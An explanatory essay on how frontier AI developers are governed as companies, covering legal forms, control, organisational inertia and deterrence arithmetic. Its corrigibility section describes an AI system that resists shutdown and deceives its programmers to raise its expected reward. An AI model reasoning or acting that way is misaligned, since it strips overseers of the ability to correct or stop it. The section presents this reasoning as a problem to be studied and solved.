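# Governing AI developers as companies: incentives, resistance to correction and regulatory design

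## AI developers as companies, and who can correct them

Companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Like firms in banking or medicine, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI raise money from investors, hire staff, sell products and have boards of directors. Governing AI therefore largely means governing companies, which involves a difficulty that lawyers and economists know from other industries. A company will often continue an activity after an owner, a court or a regulator has tried to stop it, even though nobody inside has set out to resist.

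The difficulty matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their own leaders describe the possible damage in terms that few other industries use. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its October 2026 share prospectus. Investors still bought the shares, and Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of the November offering at about $93.5 billion.

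### What counts as a correction

A correction is an act by an owner, board, employee, customer, court or regulator meant to change, stop or reverse what a company does. The term applies whether or not the act is justified. A board that dismisses a reckless chief executive is attempting a correction, and so are investors who force out a cautious one.

Some corrections aim to change how a company runs its business, for instance by requiring it to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. These need continued monitoring, because staff can return to their old practices when nobody is checking. Other corrections aim to halt an activity, such as the sale of a particular model. Outsiders can check a halt more easily, though a developer may keep using a withdrawn model internally. A halt also costs the company revenue from the first day, so the pressure to lift it begins immediately.

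The remaining form is undoing harm, which is often literally impossible. OpenAI faces several wrongful-death suits alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, contributed to self-harm and violence, as Fortune (2026) reported. A court can award the families money, but it cannot reverse a death. A developer also cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and others have copied them. Where harm is irreversible, correction has to come early and through the other two forms.

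One body may hold more than one kind of power. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Six groups can attempt a correction, and each has one main lever:

- Shareholders vote directors in and out.
- Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive.
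- Employees withhold their work, most forcefully by threatening to leave together.
- Customers take their business elsewhere.
- Courts order a company to pay or to stop, once someone has sued.
- Regulators set binding rules and penalise companies that break them.

The ways to correct an AI company differ in who can use them and when. A court has to wait for a claimant with a good case, and claimants can lose. In May 2026, a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, in his suit over the company's departure from its nonprofit origins. Officials can sometimes act before a company makes a change. When OpenAI wanted to reorganise in 2025, it first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. The talks took nearly a year, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

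### The company in law

A corporation is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued separately from the people who own it or work for it. The families with claims over ChatGPT are suing OpenAI itself, and any damages would come mainly from the company's funds, regardless of who wrote the code or approved the release. Separate legal personality also makes a company durable. Its contracts, debts and ways of working remain when chief executives and engineers leave.

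Limited liability follows from this separation. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Someone who bought a share in Anthropic's offering for $83 can lose at most $83, even if one of the company's models were to cause the kind of catastrophe that the prospectus mentions. Suppose that a developer with assets of $100 billion caused harm of $1 trillion. The owners would lose the $100 billion, and the victims or taxpayers would bear the other $900 billion. If the risk had instead produced a gain, the owners would have kept all of it. Legislators accept this imbalance because few people would buy shares in a large enterprise if doing so put their houses at risk.

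Shareholders elect a company's directors but do not manage the company themselves. The directors appoint the chief executive and make the largest decisions, such as whether to sell the business. In return, they owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interest before their own. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the prevailing norm ties these duties to shareholders' financial returns. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that under this norm, directors should put profit ahead of safety when the two conflict.

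In practice, directors' legal duties leave them room to put safety ahead of short-term revenue. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake in the result. If a board delayed a new model by three months for extra safety tests and shareholders sued over the lost revenue, the board could expect to win, because it could argue that a disaster would have cost them more. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that safety-minded managers have this leeway, but doubt that many will use it, because so many other business norms and practices push managers towards profit.

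Two ideas from economics explain why duties of this sort are not enough. The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. Shareholders rely on directors in this way, and directors rely on managers. At OpenAI, a group of staff assesses the risks of a new model, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The directors can overrule that decision, but they have to rely largely on evidence that the chief executive's employees have prepared.

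Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups, commonly deal with the problem by insisting on board seats along with their shares (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). From those seats they can hire and fire senior managers, approve pay and budgets, and influence a sale of the company. The board answers to the stockholders, and the venture firms often hold most of the votes.

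An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody outside a transaction. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the harm falls on that person, who took no part in the transaction between the user and the developer. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe external costs ranging from this kind of defamation to disinformation, job loss and threats to humanity as a whole. They argue that a single careful company can do little about the most serious threats if its competitors press ahead. AI also has large external benefits, including new inventions and higher productivity, and a correction that merely slows everything down would hold these back too.

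Principal-agent problems and externalities call for different correctors. A board that controlled its managers perfectly on the shareholders' behalf would solve the principal-agent problem but not the externality. It might even make the externality worse, because a manager's private scruples could no longer prevent the company from taking a profitable risk. Shareholders and directors have good reason to correct waste and self-dealing. They have much less reason to correct a practice that enriches the company at the expense of outsiders, unless a court or regulator makes it costly or the company's legal form changes whom the directors must serve.

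### Whom directors must serve

In an ordinary company, the shareholders can correct the board. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the consequences with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer so far exceeded the valuation by the directors' advisers that, on Gadinis's account, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. A board has leeway over the timing of a product, but it has less when a very large sum is at stake.

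A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Google's slogan "Don't Be Evil", which it featured in its 2004 prospectus, created no such legal obligation. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered the buyer's character as well as the price.

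Views differ on how much the obligation achieves. OpenAI presents the PBC form as a way to advance its mission and commercial success together. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider it weak protection, because a board can treat the public purpose as a pretext and the statutes contain little to stop it. Delaware's enforcement rules support the sceptics, because only shareholders with a minimum holding, not the people the public purpose is supposed to protect, can sue directors for failing to strike the required balance. Experience offers little guidance, because the PBCs whose shares already traded publicly, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

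A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its mission, and any surplus must go back into that mission rather than to private owners. This removes the conflict between profit and purpose but creates two other problems. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, which puts it at a severe disadvantage in an industry that needs as much capital as AI does. Its directors also usually choose their own successors, and there are no shareholders to vote them out or sue them. Outsiders therefore have few ways to correct a board that strays from its mission, the main one being action by the state attorney general.

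OpenAI has tried to combine the forms. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 when donations fell short, and in October 2025 turned that subsidiary into a PBC under the nonprofit's control. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes one of the conditions the attorneys general attached, which is unusual in company law. The PBC's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security. In other decisions, such as setting prices, they still have to balance profit against purpose.

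Those roles may be hard for people to keep apart. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company. The nonprofit also grows richer as the company does. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

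### Who controls the main developers

Legal form determines whom directors must serve, but owning most of a company does not always bring the power to choose its directors. Many technology companies issue more than one class of share, which lets founders sell most of the company and keep most of the votes. According to figures that Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

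The position in December 2026 was as follows.

| Developer | Legal form | Ultimate controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director |
| Anthropic | PBC, trading on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | An independent trust, which elects most of the board; the seven founders, who hold 50.1% of most other votes |
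| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, through shares with extra votes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive, through shares with extra votes |
| Microsoft AI | Division of Microsoft, an ordinary listed company | No single holder; shareholders elect the board with one vote per share |
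| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | Elon Musk, chief executive, who holds most of the votes |

Two of these rows changed during 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company, merged with xAI and then raised $75 billion from public investors in June (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). It is a Texas corporation (SpaceX, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). Anthropic went public in November. OpenAI may be next; it filed confidential paperwork in June but had not settled on a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A listing would not necessarily weaken the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, because a special share would let the nonprofit keep choosing the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

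Shareholder votes, the first lever on the list above, therefore have little effect at most frontier developers. Anthropic tells buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Microsoft is the only company in the table whose outside shareholders could realistically replace the board. At the others, a few founders, trustees or foundation directors hold that power, so correcting the company from within depends largely on whether they are willing and able to use it.

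In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had undisputed authority to dismiss the chief executive and was willing to use it. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the next day, investors and staff were pressing for his return. On 20 November Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI, announced that it would hire him, and nearly 670 of some 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned on 22 November (Fan and Nguyen), and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

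An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, so it is poor evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. It is better evidence that legal authority alone does not make a correction last. The dismissal had the law behind it but was reversed after five days, while the correction the employees demanded in their letter, which had no legal force, has held for three years. This raises the question of why corrections of such companies fail and what makes them hold.

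## How companies resist correction without aiming to

According to research on AI safety, corrections can fail because anything with a goal has reason to resist a change that would stop it from reaching that goal. Some companies fit this description some of the time. But corrections also fail where nobody has such a goal, because of how industries grow and how large organisations work.

### The argument from goals

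In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2016) illustrates the argument with a machine whose only goal is to play good chess. The machine can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because with a different one it would play less chess. Omohundro applies the same logic to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies.

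Corrigibility is the opposite property, a readiness to accept correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions for a corrigible AI system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
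- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

Rewarding a system for shutting down is hard because too small a reward encourages it to avoid shutdown and too large a reward encourages it to provoke one. Suppose a system scores 100 points if it keeps running and 20 if it shuts down when its programmers press a button. If there is an even chance that they will press it, the system's expected score is 60. Deceiving the programmers would cut the chance of a press to one in ten but take 10 points off the system's score whenever it keeps running. Its expected score would still rise to 83. If shutting down also scored 100 points, deception would only lower the expected score. If shutting down scored 200, the system would do best by behaving badly enough to make the programmers press the button.

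Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. A system has a reason to prevent its shutdown if the reward for shutting down is too small, and a reason to cause it if the reward is too large. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements for safe shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a method that rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected all updates. In navigation puzzles and coding tasks, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no update came.

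A company that cared only about profit would reason about an order to withdraw a product much as the system in the example reasons about the button. But the argument is based on an agent that pursues one goal consistently, and companies often do not.

### Selection without intention

Habits can spread through an industry without anyone choosing them. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) observed that managers cannot know in advance which decision will bring the most profit. Companies that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Someone who knew where the petrol was could predict which road would still have traffic.

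Selection can favour a habit only if the habit lasts or others copy it. In Alchian's account, companies copy whatever their successful rivals seem to have in common, and this imitation plays the role that heredity plays in biology. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter focused on routines, a company's settled ways of doing things. Their *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), as Hodgson summarises it, applied the Darwinian ideas of variation, replication and selection to companies.

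Applied to correction, the argument has three premises:

1. Companies differ in how they respond to correction.
2. Companies that resist grow faster than companies that comply.
3. Each company keeps its way of responding for a long time.

If all three hold, companies that resist correction will make up a growing share of the industry. If they start with half of its revenue and grow 10% a year while compliant companies grow 5%, their share after t years is 1.10ᵗ / (1.10ᵗ + 1.05ᵗ), or about 61% after 10 years and 80% after 30. This growth doesn't require any company to become more resistant or any manager to want the outcome.

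### How much selection explains

Companies differ in their readiness to change. In *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, Kelly and Amburgey (1991) followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985 and recorded every change of basic strategy, such as adding cargo to a passenger business or buying a company in another industry. Many made none, while some made several.

Whether resisters grow faster depends heavily on enforcement, because fines, lost contracts and bans can shrink the growth gap or reverse it. The table shows how the resisters' share would change from an equal start if compliant companies always grew 5% a year.

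| Resisters' annual growth | Share after 10 years | Share after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 61% | 80% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 48% | 43% |
| 0% | 38% | 19% |

Selection alone would therefore take decades to have much effect if enforcement made resisters grow only slightly more slowly than their rivals. Such enforcement would have to work mainly by persuading companies to change their behaviour.

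Even a real advantage may do little for a company's growth. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe* (Dosi, Moschella and Tamagni) found only a weak relationship between manufacturers' productivity and their growth in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. If productivity has so little effect, a habit of resisting regulators probably has less, unless the corrections it avoids are very expensive. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that selection among new American firms had more effect in services, in low-technology industries and where a few large companies did not dominate. It may therefore have less effect in frontier AI, a high-technology industry with very few competitors.

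Resistance might also help a company survive by sparing it the disruption of change. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that changing an organisation's core features makes its work less reliable and so raises its risk of failure. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) derives a related theorem that selection raises the median level of inertia over time in a closed population of organisations.

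Kelly and Amburgey found that changes of strategy had no significant effect on an airline's risk of failure, so their data do not support the idea that change is dangerous. The earlier studies they review gave mixed results. Among savings and loan associations in California, for instance, three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five did not. However, the airlines mostly chose their own changes, and a change that a regulator imposes could be more disruptive.

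The same data better support the premise that companies keep responding in the same ways. Airlines that had made one kind of strategic change were more likely to make the same kind again, and generally less likely to make other kinds. After the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, ending government control of fares and entry to the industry, airlines became less likely to diversify or sell off subsidiaries. Kelly and Amburgey had expected the upheaval to make such changes more common.

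The biggest weakness of selection as an explanation of frontier AI is that, with only a handful of companies, luck can outweigh any effect of their habits. Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how much luck can do. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An observer who saw only those pairs might credit the leaders with skill.

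Selection also takes time, because companies form, change and fail slowly. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection of papers on the evolution of strategy and organisation warns that an industry may therefore look quite different from the pattern that selection would eventually produce. OpenAI was founded only in 2015, so even the ten-year figure covers most of its history.

Imitation may matter more than differences in growth, because it can spread a habit within months without any company failing. Lichtenberg's report on Anthropic's 2026 share offering traced parts of Anthropic's dual-class structure to those Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk use at their companies. This structure leaves public shareholders with little power to correct yet another frontier developer. Companies can also imitate good practices, so imitation alone does not favour resistance to correction.

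### Routines, commitments and divided work

Selection explains little about a handful of young companies, so most of the explanation must lie inside them. Hannan and Freeman use the term structural inertia for the tendency of an organisation's routines, commitments and internal interests to keep it on its existing course. In their theory, as Kelly and Amburgey describe it, inertia comes from the qualities that make organisations useful. Customers and investors want reliable products and an account of how decisions were made. To provide both, an organisation standardises its work, and its members then defend the arrangements that serve their interests.

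An organisation has high inertia in this sense if it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change. Taking a year to revise safety procedures may be fast enough for a bank, but it is too slow for an AI developer that releases a new model every few months.

The theory also predicts that an organisation's core features are harder to change than its other features. The core features are its stated goals, its lines of authority, its main technology and the kinds of customers it serves. Correcting a frontier developer often affects several of these at once. For example, an order to stop offering a model to businesses affects both the technology and the customers, whereas an order to publish a safety report may affect neither.

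Suppose a regulator tells a developer to add a month of safety testing before each release. The developer's executives accept the order, but its sales staff have already promised customers the next model by a certain date, and its engineers have planned their work around it. The existing schedule has no time for the new tests, so someone has to argue for them at every release, while the old steps happen without discussion.

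Past commitments add to the pressure. Suppose the developer has signed a five-year contract for computing power. It has to pay for the computers during the month of testing, whether or not the new model is bringing in revenue. Money already spent cannot be recovered and should not affect the decision, but the remaining payments are a real cost of delay. Correction is now much more expensive than it would have been before the company signed the contract, although nobody signed it to make correction harder.

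Pay influences which problems people notice. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) points out that companies give executives, directors and other key employees options to buy shares, so the people who are supposed to restrain the company gain when its share price rises. A product manager with such options can bias reports about the new tests without lying, by looking harder for evidence that the tests are causing delays than for evidence that they are catching problems. If each level of management does the same, the chief executive will receive honest but one-sided reports.

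Large companies also divide the work of complying. The legal department interprets the order, a research team designs the tests, engineers run them, managers review the results and the sales department changes the dates it has promised. If each of these five steps has an independent 90% chance of going right, the whole correction has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵). Everyone involved could truthfully say they usually do their part. Unless one person is responsible for the final result, it may be nobody's job to notice that the correction has failed.

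### When a board's votes do not add up

Directors can fail to make a correction even when they all reason well and have no stake in the outcome. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied how this happens when a group votes on connected questions. Suppose three directors agree that the company should halt a model if and only if it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. They then vote as follows.

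| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Are its safeguards inadequate? | Should the company halt it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's answers are consistent, the majority's answers are not. Two of the three directors think the model is dangerous, two think its safeguards are inadequate, and two vote against halting it. An outside evaluator could convince a majority of the board of each finding and still fail to get the model halted.

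The outcome depends on what the board votes on. If it votes only on whether to halt the model, the model stays in use. If it votes on the two findings and lets the decision follow from them, it halts the model even though two of its three members oppose halting. Whoever sets the agenda may therefore decide the result, perhaps without realising it.

List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers for every combination of members' views. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. This is one reason they treat organised groups as agents in their own right, with views that an observer cannot simply infer from the members' views.

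The paradox arises only when directors disagree in a particular way. If each director's answer to each of the first two questions were an independent coin flip, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time. Real directors discuss a matter before they vote and often reach a consensus, so this figure is only a rough guide. The paradox is more likely to matter when a board sends the two questions to separate committees, because each may report its finding without anyone having to reconcile the two.

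### Profit and public bodies

Companies aim to make a profit, and O'Reilly argues that this is enough to explain their behaviour. He compares them to the "paperclip maximizer", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. In his view, people have already built such machines and set them to maximise profits and shareholder value. He cites as evidence oil companies that deny climate change and Purdue Pharma, which lobbied to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors who prescribed its painkiller OxyContin.

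Profit cannot be the whole explanation, because public agencies are also hard to correct and have no shareholders to gain from their resistance. Kirby Smith's essay *In-House Regulators* recounts that when President Reagan tried to cut back environmental programmes in the early 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency's budget fell but its monitoring and pollution-control activity increased. Agency staff can also resist a new administration by missing deadlines, drawing out assignments and overwhelming political appointees with information.

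The evidence on nonprofits is less clear. In one study that Kelly and Amburgey review, 389 voluntary organisations in Toronto became more likely to change their core features during two periods of new legislation. The airlines, which were profit-seeking companies, became less likely to change after deregulation. The two studies measured different kinds of change, so they do not show whether nonprofits are easier to correct.

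Companies can therefore resist correction without a profit motive, but that motive can make their resistance stronger and more selective. Inertia slows changes of all kinds, including profitable ones, while the profit motive leads a company to resist only the changes that would cost it money. If a developer takes a year to introduce a safety check but reorganises its whole sales operation in a month, inertia is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay.

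### Corrections that outlast their rules

The inertia that keeps old habits in place can also preserve a correction once the company has absorbed it. Smith calls the staff companies hire to carry out regulation "in-house regulators" and suggests that they will often keep their positions after the government relaxes the rules.

Banks hired such staff in large numbers after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation following the 2008 crisis. JPMorgan Chase had 24,000 people working on controls in 2011 and 43,000 in 2015, according to *In-House Regulators*, and its annual spending on controls rose from $6 billion to about $9 billion. By 2014, one in ten HSBC employees worked in such a role. Several banks also gave their chief risk officers direct access to the board.

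Cutting these departments would save money, so a company that simply maximised profit should do it as soon as the law allowed. Smith gives several reasons why it might not:

- Senior managers know less about regulation than the compliance staff do, and have to rely on them for advice about whether the staff are still necessary.
- Other parts of the company come to depend on the department's work. Dodd-Frank required banks to test how their portfolios would withstand a crisis, and traders can use the same data to judge whether a deal adds too much risk.
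- Directors worry that shareholders will sue them for neglecting oversight if they dismantle a monitoring system.
- Investors and analysts get used to the figures that the department produces, and may suspect bad news if the company stops publishing them.

Smith does not test this hypothesis. The hiring figures show only how banks responded when regulation tightened, not what they do when it loosens.

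A department can also survive while its purpose changes. In 2003, American regulators required investment managers to vote clients' shares in the clients' best interests, and most large managers set up teams to decide how to vote. According to Smith, State Street's team later also became part of the company's sales effort. The company used its votes to press for more women on corporate boards and advertised the policy with "Fearless Girl", a statue it placed opposite Wall Street's bronze bull. Smith thinks the team would probably continue if regulators withdrew the rule. Its survival would be weak evidence that it was still doing what they had intended.

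For AI developers, Smith's argument suggests that a correction will last longer if it creates a group with its own budget, expertise and access to the board. A safety team whose test results the product engineers also need would be harder to abolish than one whose only output is a report to the regulator. The timing of a correction also matters, because a young company has fewer routines to displace, and those it adopts early, good or bad, will be harder to remove later.

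### Inability and disagreement

A company may fail to carry out a correction because it is unable to, not because it is resisting. It cannot recall published model weights, for example, and current methods may be unable to ensure that a chatbot never makes a false statement about a real person. Penalties will not help in such cases, although a later deadline or a narrower requirement might.

Inertia can look like inability from outside, because a company may sincerely report that its present systems do not allow the change. But a company held back by inertia could comply if it reorganised. A regulator can ask what the company needs to comply, provide the time or information it requests, and see whether it makes progress. If a rival of similar size has already made the change, a claim of inability is hard to believe.

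A company can also make itself unable to comply. If a developer published a model's weights after learning that a court was about to restrict the model, it would be resisting correction. Publishing them long before, for good reasons, would limit the court's power just as much.

Companies may also object because they think a correction is mistaken, and they are sometimes right. A required test might measure the wrong thing or expose information that criminals could use. A company that disagrees in good faith states its objection openly, gives evidence that others can check, says what would change its mind, and complies if it loses the argument. A developer that appeals against an order while obeying it is using the legal system as intended. If a developer raises a new objection each time an old one fails, and carries on as before, its stated reasons are probably not the real ones.

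These explanations can overlap. A company's engineers may disagree with a test, its executives may be willing to introduce it, and its software may be unable to run it for another two months. A corrector who treats all of this as defiance will waste effort and may lose the executives' support.

### Companies and misaligned AI

Several writers have described companies as a kind of artificial intelligence. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, calls corporations artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. O'Reilly calls them "slow AIs", a phrase he borrows from the novelist Charlie Stross. If the comparison is sound, people have centuries of experience controlling something like a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

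The comparison is most useful as a guide to what correction requires. The four conditions for a corrigible AI system also make sense for a company. The company should let its regulators and owners correct it, refrain from deceiving them, report safety measures that have broken down, and preserve their powers when it creates a subsidiary or reorganises. The last condition was at stake when OpenAI reorganised in 2025.

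Companies and AI systems can also both resist correction without malice, but for different reasons. The chess machine in Omohundro's example resists being turned off because that would interfere with its goal. Engineers and sales staff who keep to their old release schedule do so because of habits, promises and incentives that nobody has brought together into a single plan.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* describes how companies differ from superintelligent AI. Companies do far better than individuals at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner, but they gain much less on problems that depend on one line of thought. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would have played the board game Go about as well as its best player. Companies are also often worse at strategy than their cleverest employee, and they do not pursue their aims consistently enough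 to count as maximising anything. Their employees and directors will not do everything they could to keep the company alive.

These weaknesses help anyone trying to correct a company. A court can penalise an executive personally, even when breaking the law would have benefited the company. Employees who agree with a regulator can tell it how the company really works, or refuse to carry out an instruction. A misaligned AI system might have no comparable divisions for its programmers to exploit, and it might act faster than they could respond.

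The remedies also differ. Soares and colleagues hope to build AI systems that never have a reason to resist correction. They are wary of adding penalties to a system that does have one, because it would look for ways around them. Nobody can redesign a company's goals so directly, and changing its charter may have little effect while its contracts, pay and routines stay the same. But a regulator can often improve matters without settling what the company ultimately values, for example by requiring it to make one executive responsible for a safety test.

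All of this depends on people doing the company's work. If a developer handed most of its research and management to its own AI models, it could work faster than a human organisation and would have fewer employees who could object. Its resistance to correction might then depend on whether the models were corrigible.

Among companies that people still run, the comparison with a goal-driven AI fits best where a few managers hold most of the power, share the same financial interest and can foresee the losses a correction would cause. These managers can calculate whether resisting is worthwhile, as the system with the shutdown button does.

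## When resisting correction pays

The economist Gary Becker gave this kind of calculation its standard form in 1968, in a paper on crime. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. To prevent this, the authorities have to meet the deterrence condition:

G < p × F

G is the gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance that the company will pay a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty.

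The gain from breaking a rule is the extra profit a developer makes compared with following it. If a developer skips a required safety test and releases a model early, it gains the profit from the extra weeks of sales, the money saved on the test, and any customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. The gain excludes most of the model's earnings, because the developer could have made them after the test.

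The chance that a breach leads to a payment, p, depends on every step in between. If regulators have a 60% chance of discovering that the test is missing, and then a 50% chance of proving it in court, p is 30%. The company's behaviour depends on what its managers believe p to be when they decide, which may be higher or lower than the real chance.

The penalty is everything the company would lose, valued at the time of the decision. A distant loss counts for less because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At an interest rate of 10%, it can cover a €1 billion fine due in ten years by setting aside about €386 million today.

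The formula treats the company as a single decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, but its managers may have different incentives. An executive can collect a bonus for this year's release and leave before the company is fined, or may fear a public scandal more than the shareholders fear the fine.

### A fine too small to deter

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €30 billion would gain €2 billion by releasing a model without the delay that a safety rule requires. The law caps fines at 3% of turnover, which is €900 million. Even if the company were certain to be fined the maximum, it would still gain €1.1 billion. If the chance of that fine were 30%, the expected fine would be only €270 million. To deter the company then, the fine would have to exceed €2 billion ÷ 0.3, or about €6.7 billion, which is 22% of turnover and more than seven times the cap.

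A company that is caught usually loses more than the fine. Suppose that detection would also lead to €1.5 billion in lawsuit costs, €2 billion in lost profit from customers who leave, and an order from the regulator to take the model off the market for three months, which would cost €3 billion. The table adds these losses one at a time.

| Losses after detection | Total | Expected loss at a 30% chance | Chance needed to deter |
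| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | €0.9 billion | €0.27 billion | No chance is high enough |
| Fine and lawsuits | €2.4 billion | €0.72 billion | 83% |
| Fine, lawsuits and lost customers | €4.4 billion | €1.32 billion | 45% |
| All of these and a three-month withdrawal | €7.4 billion | €2.22 billion | 27% |

At a 30% chance, the company complies only if it expects all four losses. The table overstates the authorities' leverage because it assumes that the losses always occur together. In practice, there may be no claimants to bring lawsuits, and customers may stay. Only field evidence can show how companies respond to each kind of penalty.

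The order to withdraw the model is the strongest deterrent in this example, and the cap on fines does not limit it. An order can be even more effective before the release, because a company that needs permission to launch never gets the head start that a penalty would otherwise have to outweigh.

### Why higher fines meet a ceiling

Lawmakers could raise the cap, but a company cannot pay more than it has, so it takes too little care to prevent harms larger than its assets. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

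The developer in the earlier example has assets of $100 billion and could cause $1 trillion of harm. Suppose a $1 billion safety measure would cut the chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, making it well worth its price to society, but would save the company only $500 million in expected damages. A company guided by damages alone would not buy it. A court could not change that by doubling the award, because damages of $1 trillion would already bankrupt the company.

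In 1981, the law professor John Coffee described a related limit, the deterrence trap. It arises when detection is unlikely, even if the company could easily pay for the harm. In Coffee's example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of detection is below 10%, the fine needed to deter the crime is more than the company is worth. For the developer with €2 billion to gain and assets of, say, €40 billion, the same would be true at any chance below 5%. A fine would also start to hurt people who had done nothing wrong long before it reached that size.

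*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) points out that larger fines also make concealment more worthwhile. Suppose the developer could cut the chance of a penalty from 30% to 20% by spending €300 million on hiding the evidence. With a fine of €900 million, this would save it €90 million on average, less than the concealment costs. With a fine of €6.7 billion, it would save €670 million. Because the chance of a penalty would then be only 20%, the authorities would need a fine of €10 billion to deter the developer, which would make further concealment even more attractive.

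Shapira and Zingales note that judges and jurors rarely raise an award to make up for a low chance of detection, and often hesitate to impose one that looks disproportionate. A company that sees a large judgment coming can also delay the case and pay out its money as dividends in the meantime.

### DuPont and C8

Outsiders can rarely check whether a real company faced such a choice, because they do not see the figures its managers saw. The chemical company DuPont is an exception, because lawsuits made thousands of its internal documents public. Shapira and Zingales used them to reconstruct the costs and benefits of one decision. They also searched decades of press coverage for the names of the people responsible and interviewed participants in the dispute.

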